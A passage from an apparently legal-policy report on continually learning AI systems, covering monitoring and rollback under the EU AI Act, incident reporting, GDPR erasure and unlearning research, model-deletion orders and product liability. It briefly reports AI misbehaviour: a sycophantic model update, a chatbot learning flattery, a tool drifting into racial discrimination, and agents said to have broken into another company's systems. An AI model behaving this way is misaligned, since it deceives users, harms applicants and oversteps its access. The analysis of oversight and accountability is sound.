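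Article 72 does not specify how often to test or how large a decline requires action. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for monitoring plans, but the 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template. Both are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties begin for hiring and credit-scoring systems. The legislators wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. The change also leaves each provider to decide how much decline to tolerate before acting.

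### Setting an alarm and restoring an earlier version

A basic monitoring scheme has five steps:

1. Before release, the provider assembles a reference set of cases with known answers and keeps it out of the system's learning material.
2. It records how the released version performs on the set.
3. It repeats the test at regular intervals and also checks a sample of recent real cases.
4. If the number of errors reaches a set limit, staff pause the learning and investigate.
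5. If the system has become worse, they restore an earlier version that they saved.

Testing the system on both the reference set and recent cases helps to find the cause of a drop in performance. A lower score on the reference set means the system has changed. If it does worse only on recent cases, the applicants or patients have probably changed, and restoring an old version is unlikely to help.

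The limit in step 4 involves a trade-off between false alarms and late detection. Suppose a provider checks 400 recent decisions each week from a system that normally gets 10% wrong. The provider expects about 40 errors, but chance alone will often move the number by six or more in either direction. If the system then learns something harmful and its error rate rises to 13%, the expected number is about 52. At 5,000 decisions a week, that rise in the error rate means 150 extra mistakes a week until somebody notices.

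| Errors that trigger the alarm | False alarms while the system is sound | Average time to detect the fault | Extra mistakes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | About 3 a year | 1.6 weeks | About 230 |
| 55 or more | About 1 every 2 years | 2.9 weeks | About 430 |
| 60 or more | Fewer than 1 in 10 years | 7.5 weeks | About 1,100 |

The right choice depends on how serious a false alarm is compared with a missed fault. A hospital might accept three unnecessary investigations a year, while a company that recommends films would not. Checking more cases reduces both kinds of mistake. With 1,600 cases a week and an alarm at 190 errors, the provider would have about as few false alarms as in the middle row and a better than 90% chance of detecting the fault in the first week. But somebody has to establish the correct answer in four times as many cases. Adding up the excess errors over several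 weeks, instead of judging each week separately, also helps to detect slow drift.

After an alarm, the provider has to find the last good version. If it saved a version every night for two months, it can search all 60 in about six tests by testing the middle one, discarding the half that cannot contain the change, and repeating. For an agent, each saved version has to include the agent's notes, tools and settings as well as its weights.

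OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because it had the previous version ready. Restoring an old version of a system that learns continually also discards everything useful it has learned since. If the harmful material is still in the data, the system may learn it again. Other systems may have adjusted to the newer version, so the hospital should test a rollback as carefully as any other update. Article 15 mentions backup plans only as one possible way to make a system robust, and does not expressly require providers to save earlier versions.

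### Reporting an incident without destroying the evidence

If a high-risk system causes serious harm, its provider must tell the authorities. A "serious incident" is a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
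- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* generally allows up to 15 days to report an incident after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several EU countries.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a significant drop in accuracy as an incident or malfunction, but the provider has to report it only if it leads to serious harm. Harm to fundamental rights meets that threshold only if the interference is significant and on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. It is hard to say when a system that gradually becomes less accurate for older applicants reaches that point. The reporting deadline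 also runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that rarely measured its system's performance could put off reporting. The duty to monitor actively therefore matters for incident reports too.

After an incident, the provider must investigate without delay. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to the draft, such alterations can include updating software, overwriting training data and modifying logs. A system that learns every night could make all of these changes by itself. The safest course would be to stop the learning at once, copy the faulty version with its data and logs, and only then restore an earlier version for users. Restoring the earlier version first might repair the fault but destroy the evidence of its cause.

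The Commission published the draft guidance with a reporting template in September 2025, almost two months after the legal deadline. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes a five-section form that begins with administrative information and data about the system. For a learning system, the most useful addition would be the exact version in use at the time of the incident and the date of its last update.

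Sources disagree about when the reporting duty begins. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, while Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the postponed dates that apply to the other high-risk duties. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but did not mention the chapter on incident reports. The duty may therefore already be formally in force, but it has little to apply to until the classification rules take effect.

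### When every user has a different copy

This kind of monitoring assumes there is one system to test. If each user's copy learns separately, as Wilf-Townsend thinks might happen, a provider with a million users has a million systems to test. Even the most cautious alarm in the table goes off by chance in about one in a thousand weekly tests, so the provider would get roughly 1,000 false alarms a week. It would also have to mark 400 answers from each copy, or 400 million a week, so software would have to do nearly all the marking.

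The provider could test a random sample instead. If one copy in a thousand had learned to help with cyberattacks, testing 3,000 copies would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The provider would then know the problem existed but would have found only about three of the thousand dangerous copies. Sampling is a good way to decide whether to change the learning method for everyone, but not a good way to find particular copies.

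Separate copies also have no common baseline. An assistant used by a nurse should differ after a year from one used by a novelist, and a lower score on a general test may only mean that a copy has specialised. The provider can compare each copy with the version it started from, but has to decide which differences are acceptable. Some limits, such as refusing to write malicious code, could apply to every copy, while others, such as how bluntly to criticise a user's work, depend on the user.

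To find out why a copy has changed, the provider may have to read about a user's medical worries or a client's secrets. A less intrusive method would be to test each copy with standard questions on the user's device and send back only the scores. This could show that a copy had become dangerous without revealing the conversations that made it so. However, a user who wanted a dangerous copy might falsify the results.

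European privacy law favours the less intrusive method. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company use personal data for a "legitimate interest", such as keeping its product safe, under certain conditions. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains that the use must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve its purpose. People's rights and reasonable expectations must not outweigh the company's interest. A provider would therefore find it hard to justify reading everyone's conversations if test questions were enough, but easier to justify reading a few after a copy had failed.

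### Personal data inside the weights

A system that learns from its users may also learn facts about people who have never used it. If an employee tells an assistant about a colleague's illness, and the assistant trains on the conversation overnight, its weights may change so that it is more likely to repeat the fact. If several people use the same assistant, it could repeat the fact to one of them. Different facts and abilities share the same weights, so deleting a single weight usually would not erase the fact.

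The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example if a company used the data unlawfully. Velli (2024) notes that an authority can also order deletion on its own initiative, and that either kind of deletion may be technically complex to carry out on an AI model.

Whether this right applies to a model's weights depends on whether the model is anonymous. According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it, or of obtaining that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Authorities have to judge this case by case, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. A developer can collect evidence about a frozen model once and update that evidence as extraction methods improve, but if a model learns every night,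 a single new conversation could change the answer.

The opinion also considers what happens if a developer used personal data unlawfully in training:

- If the model still contains the data and the same company operates it, the effect on later use depends on the circumstances.
- If another company operates it, that company should have made an appropriate check of how the developer obtained the data.
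- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the original breach should not affect its later use.

The last possibility offers developers a way to repair a past mistake, but it is less dependable for a system that keeps learning from users, because new personal data may enter the weights the next day and the GDPR would apply to that data. According to the law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, authorities could respond to a breach with fines, temporary limits on processing, erasure of some or all of the data set, or an order to retrain the model.

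### Retraining and approximate unlearning

The most reliable way to remove a record is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. The new model was never trained on the record, so nobody has to prove that the record's influence is gone. For the model in the earlier bank example, retraining would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations, as much computation as 60,000 days of the bank's own training.

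Saved versions can greatly reduce the computation this takes. Suppose a customer's record entered the bank's model on night 210 and the customer asks for its erasure after night 300. The bank can restore the version from night 209 and repeat the following 91 nights of training without the record. At 10²¹ operations a night, that takes about 9 × 10²² operations, roughly 0.15% of the number needed to train the model from scratch.

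The method creates its own privacy problem, because the bank has to keep all the later training data, including other customers' records, in case it needs to repeat the training. The bank must also delete or rebuild every saved version from night 210 onwards, which could conflict with the duty to preserve evidence after an incident. The GDPR makes an exception for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation. This may allow the bank to lock away a faulty version for investigators, but not to keep using it.

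Approximate unlearning avoids most of the retraining by adjusting the finished model. One simple method reverses the sign in the formula for ordinary training:

θ_new = θ_old + η · ∇L_forget(θ_old)

Here L_forget is the model's error on the record it should forget, and this step increases that error. Developers usually combine the step with training on other material so that the model doesn't lose unrelated abilities.

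After unlearning, a model may no longer repeat the information but still contain it. Deeb and Roger tested for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They used unlearning methods on a set of facts, retrained the models on some of those facts, and asked about the others. The facts were independent, so learning some should not have taught the models the rest. Yet the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on facts from their initial training, which suggests that most of the information had remained in the weights.

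Quantisation, a routine step that stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, can bring back information the model was meant to forget. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that, with unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before quantisation and 83% after quantisation to four bits per weight. The unlearning had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding removed much of the change.

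A more recent method works better but needs more computation. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) takes a model that has undergone unlearning and trains a partly scrambled copy to imitate its answers. The copy picks up the behaviour but much less of the hidden knowledge. In small artificial tests, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the material, using 60% to 80% of the computation. That is a saving, but a company could hardly repeat the process for every request.

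These experiments removed bodies of knowledge or skills, so they do not show how well a company could erase one person's record. Deeb and Roger brought the facts back by deliberately retraining their models, but a system that learns in use keeps training as part of its normal operation, which could also restore what was removed. A company that relied on approximate unlearning would need to keep checking that the information had not returned.

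Unlearning could also create work under the AI Act. CERRE lists it among the changes to a model that may alter a system's risks, so a provider that obeys an erasure order could substantially modify its product in doing so. The provider can reduce this risk by planning for erasure and testing it in the first assessment. Keeping personal facts in separate notes would make erasure simpler, provided the system had not also trained on them.

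### Orders to delete whole models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to delete whole models. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to the 2019 case of Cambridge Analytica, which had improperly collected data from Facebook users. The FTC required the company to delete the data and any algorithms that came from it "in whole or in part". In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo-storage company, ninety days to destroy any models it had developed with unlawfully collected user data. According to Jotwell, the reasoning is that companies should not profit from models trained on data they obtained wrongfully.

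The FTC soon applied the remedy more widely. A 2022 settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, required a $1.5 million penalty and the deletion of any models built on the children's data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) suggests that deletion might become a standard penalty even where the use of models was not the real issue. CyberScoop reports that the FTC later ordered Amazon's camera company Ring to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2026) finds that the remedy has expanded well beyond its original use, and examines what makes it appropriate for a particular harm.

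Deleting a model avoids the uncertainty of unlearning and deters companies from collecting data unlawfully. It suits a small model with one purpose, which the company can rebuild from lawful data. If the words "in part" were applied literally to a general model that learns in use, the company could have to delete every version since the first unlawful record, along with everything the model had lawfully learned from millions of other people. An order to return to the last version before the breach would be more proportionate, but only a company that had kept that version could obey it.

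Giving each user a separate copy of an assistant makes erasure easier, because the provider can erase what one user taught it by deleting that user's copy and starting again from the common version. This does not help a colleague whose illness the user mentioned. The colleague may not know that the copy exists, and the provider would have to search a million private copies to find the one that had learned about the illness.

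## Who is liable for harm from behaviour learned after sale

Erasing what a system has learned does not compensate the people it has already injured. If the system learned the harmful behaviour after its maker sold it, it may not be obvious who should pay them.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody to hold liable. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

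No manual can describe everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that experiments with its gait, learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. The parents did not tell it to gallop, and the maker did not program it to. In another example, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money.

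Matthias thinks better engineering would not remove the problem. A machine that learns by trial and error has to try actions that may turn out badly, so its maker must permit some mistakes. People often cannot supervise it either, since nobody could check every decision of a program that runs 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. Matthias also thinks society will not give up such machines, so it must either find a new way to assign responsibility or unjustly blame people for things they could not control.

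### Responsibility for releasing the machine

In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling lifts of this type if the manual did not properly explain the dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but it may be more important for the law. The maker decided that the product would learn, what it would learn to improve, and what limits it would have. Sony could not have predicted the gallop, but it could have predicted that a robot rewarded for saving power would try new ways of moving, and it could have capped the robot's speed indoors. Many legal systems hold people who keep tigers or blast rock liable on similar grounds, even if they could not have foreseen the particular accident.

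Matthias argues that even if a maker knows that 97% of its lifts run close to their best performance, this doesn't rule out a particular error. That is true, but such a statistic is enough to decide whether to sell the product and to buy insurance against the errors that will occur.

The argument also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility as the same thing. Blame seems to require some control over what happened, but a maker can owe compensation without it. Under strict liability, a maker pays for the harm its defective product causes, even if the maker was careful. If a maker took every reasonable precaution and its robot still hurt a child, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but a court could order the maker to pay the medical bills.

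Another reply is that the user is responsible, because a machine has no right of its own to act, so whoever gives it a task must answer for how it carries it out. This is convincing for a company that lets an AI agent run its purchasing, but much less so for parents who bought a toy.

The same difficulty arises with systems that do not learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that modern technology spreads tasks among many people and components, and that the more complex the system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility. In such cases, courts often let the victim recover full damages from one of several liable companies, which then settle the shares among themselves.

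### Defects that appear after sale

Strict product liability has traditionally covered only defects that existed when the product left the maker. Under the EU's 1985 law on defective products, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose later. This limit is sensible for a ladder that its owner left in the rain for ten years, or a car whose brakes a garage fitted badly.

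Whether the robot dog's maker is liable under this rule depends on how one describes the defect. The maker is not liable if the defect is the gallop, which arose after sale, but may be liable if the defect is the lack of any limit on what the dog could learn, which existed from the first day. The second description lets a court apply the old rule to a new kind of product, and in many cases it will be more accurate. But it requires the injured family to show that the maker should have designed the learning process differently, which is hard to do without seeing the design. It also fits badly when the maker's limits were good and one unusual owner gradually wore them down.

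### What the EU's new directive changes

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording covered only products marketed after that date, which left products launched on the day itself under neither law, and an amendment in May 2026 corrected this. Software now counts as a product, even when customers use it only over the internet, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* confirms. Free and open-source software falls outside the Directive if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

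Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. A recital in the Council of the European Union's text adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. This is close to a direct reply to Matthias, since it treats unpredictability as the manufacturer's choice. Not every mistake is a defect, however, and a cancer-screening program that sometimes raises a false alarm may still be as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

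Article 11 still lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that a defect arose after sale, unless the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. According to the recitals, this software includes machine-learning algorithms, and a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. If Sony could still update the robot dog, it could not avoid liability by proving that the dog learned to gallop a year after the sale.

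Under this rule, a company that gives up its ability to update a product regains the defence for anything the product learns afterwards, even though nobody can then correct it. The Directive does not require anyone to provide updates. A court could still find that a learning product sold with no means of correcting it was defective in design from the start.

A maker may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was on sale or under the maker's control. Developers of learning systems will want to use this defence because nobody can know in advance exactly what a system will learn, but an English case under the old law suggests that they may fail. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when no test could identify the infected bags. The High Court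 rejected the defence because suppliers knew that some blood carried the infection, even if they couldn't tell which. Developers similarly know, from cases such as Tay, that learning systems sometimes acquire harmful behaviour. The ruling doesn't bind EU courts, though, and they might distinguish a known infection from a kind of behaviour that nobody had seen before.

Liability can also pass to a person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service, because under Article 8 that person counts as its manufacturer. They can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. Someone who replaced a car's engine could easily prove this if sued over its seat belts, but it would be very hard for someone who retrained a neural network, because old and new abilities share the same weights.

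Liability is less clear when a product changes simply because its owner uses it. A manufacturer keeps control over modifications that it authorises or consents to, and a manufacturer that sells a product designed to learn from its owner has arguably consented to the learning. On that reading, the manufacturer remains liable for harm from behaviour the product learns in ordinary use, but a customer who deliberately retrains it against the manufacturer's instructions becomes liable instead.

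The Directive also lets victims claim the full amount from any one of the companies liable for the same damage. Companies remain fully liable even if a third party, such as a hacker, helped cause the harm, and they cannot exclude their liability by contract. But the Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work.

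The child injured by the robot dog could therefore claim, but the executive stuck on the 34th floor could not, because financial loss alone is not covered. This rule will exclude many mistakes that AI agents are likely to make. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

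### Proving what a system had learned

An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and can require it to present technical material in an understandable form. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

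Courts must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it because of technical or scientific complexity. The recitals give the example of having to explain an AI system's inner workings, and they do not require the claimant to explain why the system is hard to understand. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

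Suppose the robot dog, whose weights change every night, injures a child in May. By the time the family's lawyer writes to the company in September, the version that caused the injury may no longer exist. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has, so a company that overwrote the old version in good faith may have nothing to hand over and may not count as having refused. The family would then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulties.

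The recitals partly close this gap by treating a product that cannot keep legally required logs as breaking a safety rule. But the AI Act generally requires providers to keep the logs of high-risk systems for only six months, while an injured person has three years to sue. A cautious company would save old versions of its system for at least three years, but a company that expects those versions to hurt its case has less reason to, unless judges count their absence in the claimant's favour.

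### When the ten years start again

The Directive sets two time limits, and learning affects only one of them. The three-year limitation period runs from the day the injured person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Learning does not restart it. The ten-year expiry period, after which no claim is possible even if the person knew nothing, runs from the date the product went on the market. It restarts after a substantial modification, which can result from learning.

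Under Recital 40, if an AI system's continuous learning amounts to a substantial modification, the modified product counts as reaching the market when the modification occurs. Claims over a system sold on 1 March 2027 would normally expire on 1 March 2037, but if learning substantially modified it on 1 September 2033, they would expire on 1 September 2043. By the same reasoning, a system sold before the Directive applied might come under it if it later learned enough to become a new product.

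If a system changes slightly every night, the parties will disagree about whether and when it was substantially modified. The Directive takes its definition of substantial modification from product-safety law where that law sets a threshold. For high-risk AI systems, that law is the AI Act, whose Recital 128 excludes learning that the provider planned and assessed in advance. Planned learning therefore never restarts the ten-year liability period. If a system learns something harmful within the planned limits in its eleventh year, the provider would owe nothing under the Directive, except perhaps for injuries that were slow to appear, for which the period is 25 years.

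This seems backwards for a product whose behaviour may still be changing after a decade, but few AI systems will stay in use that long without a larger update.

### National laws in December 2026

EU countries must write the Directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that as of late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

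Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

A directive binds governments, not companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person has to sue under the existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows. If the wording does not allow it, the person may be able to claim compensation from the state.

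National laws will still differ in some ways after every country has implemented the Directive. Finland excludes the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. This difference could decide a case about a learning system. Reed Smith also reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and doubts whether the Directive permits this.

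### Learned defects in American law

American product liability is mostly state law. Courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) or its 1965 predecessor. Liability under the *Restatement* requires that the product was defective when sold or distributed, and the injured person usually has to prove this. Under the new EU rules, the maker must instead prove that the defect arose later, and often cannot use that defence at all.

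In the United States, a family injured by the robot dog would probably argue that its design was defective. They would have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as one with a speed limit or a fixed way of walking, could have reduced a foreseeable risk. They would not need to show that anyone foresaw the gallop itself if collisions with people were foreseeable. American courts give claimants wide access to a company's documents before trial, which partly offsets the heavier burden of proof.

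A manufacturer can defend itself by blaming a later modification. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the worker's injury. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its safety guard, the same court decided that a manufacturer may have to warn users about modifications it can foresee. *Robinson* would be a weak defence for the maker of the robot dog, because the dog changed in the way its maker intended and the owner did not alter it.

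The *Restatement* also recognises a duty to warn after sale, though not every state does. It applies if a reasonable seller would give a warning, which depends on four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
2. It can identify the users, who are probably unaware of the risk.
3. It can reach them with a warning on which they can act.
4. The risk is serious enough to justify the effort.

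A company that receives data from its robots and can message their owners would easily meet the second and third conditions. If forty dogs started to gallop, it would probably have to warn the other owners. This duty is limited, because a warning does not repair the product, and the *Restatement* requires a recall only if the government has ordered one or the company has begun one voluntarily.

### Whether software is a product

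These rules for products apply only if the court accepts that the software is a product. The *Restatement* defines products mainly as tangible goods, and extends the term to other things that people distribute and use in a similar way.

The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the reasoning.

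Other courts have reached different conclusions about what counts as a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for estimating the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In the 2023 litigation over social media and teenagers, a federal judge in California examined each feature separately and found that only some resembled products.

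The distinction between design and expression could be hard to maintain for a learning system. If a chatbot learns from a lonely user that flattery keeps the conversation going, the flattery is expression, but the reward that led the chatbot to learn it is design. A claimant would do better to challenge the reward rather than the flattery.

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were not careless, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law therefore rejects Matthias's responsibility gap as a complete excuse, but does not settle who should pay.

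### An insurance tool that learns to discriminate

Wilf-Townsend's insurance example is a harder test, because nobody suffers a physical injury. In it, an insurance agent's use of a tool gradually makes it discriminate by race, even though the developer of the underlying model took effective precautions before a software company adapted it for insurers. Suppose that the tool now recommends refusing 24% of Black applicants and 12% of white applicants with similar records. A rejected client could try to sue any of the three businesses:

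| Defendant | What the client must prove in the EU | What the client must prove in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance agent, or the insurer it represents | Facts that suggest discrimination, which the defendant must then disprove or justify | Usually intent, though an unjustified unequal effect may be enough for home insurance |
| Software company | Usually fault and causation, under national law | That it acted as the insurer's representative, or was careless in a way that makes it liable for financial loss |
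| Model developer | Fault and causation, despite its precautions | Carelessness and causation, despite its precautions |

The new Product Liability Directive would not help this client. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves trigger liability under the directive, according to a recital published by the Council of the European Union. If the refusal led to a medically recognised depressive illness, the client could try to sue the software company as a manufacturer, but would first have to persuade a court that an unfair recommendation made the product unsafe.

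European equality law is more useful. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers services offered to the public and prohibits practices that seem neutral but put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. The directive does not require intent, even though the agent never meant to change the tool. Once the client presents facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove there was none.

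Finding those facts is the hard part, because a rejected client does not know how the tool treated everyone else. In *Meister* (2012), a case about a job application, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no automatic right to such information, but that a company's refusal to give any can count against it.

In the United States, a claim under the federal law on equal rights to make contracts must show that the discrimination was intentional and that race made the difference to the outcome. An agent who knew nothing of the pattern would probably not be liable under this law, though one who discovered the pattern and carried on might be. Home insurance can also fall under a housing law that does not always require intent. In *Huskey v. State Farm* (2023), a federal court in Illinois let homeowners use that law to pursue part of a claim that automated fraud screening had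 an unequal effect on Black customers. For car or life insurance, the client may have to rely on state law, which is often enforced by insurance regulators rather than private individuals.

American product liability law offers little help here because it generally does not compensate financial loss alone. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) may provide a better basis for suing the software company. In that case, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to sue a maker of hiring software on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers that used it. The case concerned employment law, and a court might not extend its reasoning to insurance.

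In the EU, the agent or the insurer would probably pay first, while in the US possibly nobody would pay. The agent could try to recover the money from the software company, but only under their contract, which may limit what the company owes. The company would reply that its tool was fair on delivery and that the agent's decisions had made it unfair.

That reply is weaker than it sounds, because the software company decided that the tool would learn from each agent's decisions, and it could have compared results across all its customers or prevented the tool from drifting beyond a set limit. The company therefore seems the best candidate to bear the final cost. The developer has the weakest connection to the harm, provided its precautions worked and it did not run the later learning on its own servers.

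The answer would change if the agent had deliberately trained the tool to discriminate. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding such a user liable, but leaves open how far a developer should be liable for selling a model that people can alter in this way. If the user cannot be found or cannot pay, a rule that places all the liability on the user leaves the victim without compensation and gives the developer no reason to make its model harder to misuse.

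### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the American bills

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims in cases like the insurance example. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's breach of duty had led to the AI system's output. The proposal mentioned non-discrimination among the rights that AI could harm. A client who showed that the software company had broken a duty under the AI Act might not have had to explain how the weights had changed.

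The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes how the European Parliament split in October 2026 over reviving it. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. That reply is incomplete, because the Act regulates companies' conduct and can lead to fines but does not give victims a right to compensation.

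Recent incidents have strengthened the case for new rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute said some legislators worry that neither people nor businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run harmful experiments. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The Product Liability Directive would not cover such a case, because it compensates only individuals and a system still being tested may not yet be on the market.

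Two US Senate bills from 2025 would move liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would class AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. A business that uses a system could be liable in the developer's place if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits over AI systems that professionals use to serve clients, if the developers publish enough information about how the systems work and where they fail.

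If the RISE Act covered insurance agents, the agent in the example could be liable for a change they did not notice. The Act's protection makes some sense for a frozen model, because a professional can read about its weaknesses and allow for them. It makes much less sense for a tool that learns, because the published information would describe the model before the agent changed it. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

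### Making the AI itself liable

Some writers would avoid having to find a responsible person by giving AI systems legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property, make contracts and appear in court. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the Commission consider treating the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" that could be responsible for damage they caused. The Commission did not adopt the idea.

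Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, argues for giving AI systems limited legal personality, an argument that does not depend on whether they are conscious or deserve moral consideration. The law gives companies personality because it is useful, though companies are not conscious. Brensing argues that holding a developer or owner responsible works as long as humans really control the system, but becomes a formality once the system learns, plans and pursues goals largely by itself. Under this proposal, each AI system would operate through a company with a defined purpose, inside a holding company that people control.

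If the AI itself were liable, the insurance client would have one defendant and would not need to find out whether the developer, the software company or the agent had caused the change. This would also help with an "orphan AI", a term Brensing takes from Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind for a system that keeps operating after the person or company behind it has disappeared. Hadfield and Koh, whom Brensing also cites, point out that such a scheme works only if the AI has assets that a court can seize.

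The main weakness of holding a company controlled by an AI system liable is that its assets may not cover the damage. Suppose the company holds €50,000 and the system causes €2 million of damage. The victims would receive 2.5% of their losses, while people who had already taken profits from the company would keep them. Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already let an algorithm control a company, and Lynn LoPucki warned in a 2017 response that such entities would help people evade responsibility. An ordinary company can also be short of money, but its directors may face personal claims or prosecution, which gives them a reason to be careful. A fine would give an AI system such a reason only if somebody had designed it to respond to losing money.

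Brensing would make the human-controlled holding company ultimately liable. This would protect victims, but the AI's own legal personality would make little difference, because the people behind the system would pay in the end, much as they would under ordinary product liability. If the holding company's liability were limited, the AI's personality would matter more, but LoPucki's objection would apply again. Compulsory insurance would compensate victims more directly, and a legislature could require developers to carry it without making the AI a legal person.

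Within the EU, giving an AI system legal personality could add a defendant, but could not easily free the manufacturer from liability. The Product Liability Directive forbids countries to limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and it counts anyone who puts their own name or trademark on a product as a manufacturer. A company that sold a robot dog under its own brand could not avoid liability to an injured child by arguing that the dog was a legal person. For victims who can find no solvent defendant, the Directive lets countries set up compensation funds, preferably with private money. A fund that AI developers paid into could compensate these victims without anyone having to decide the system's legal status.

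## AI systems that help build their successors, and the law that applies

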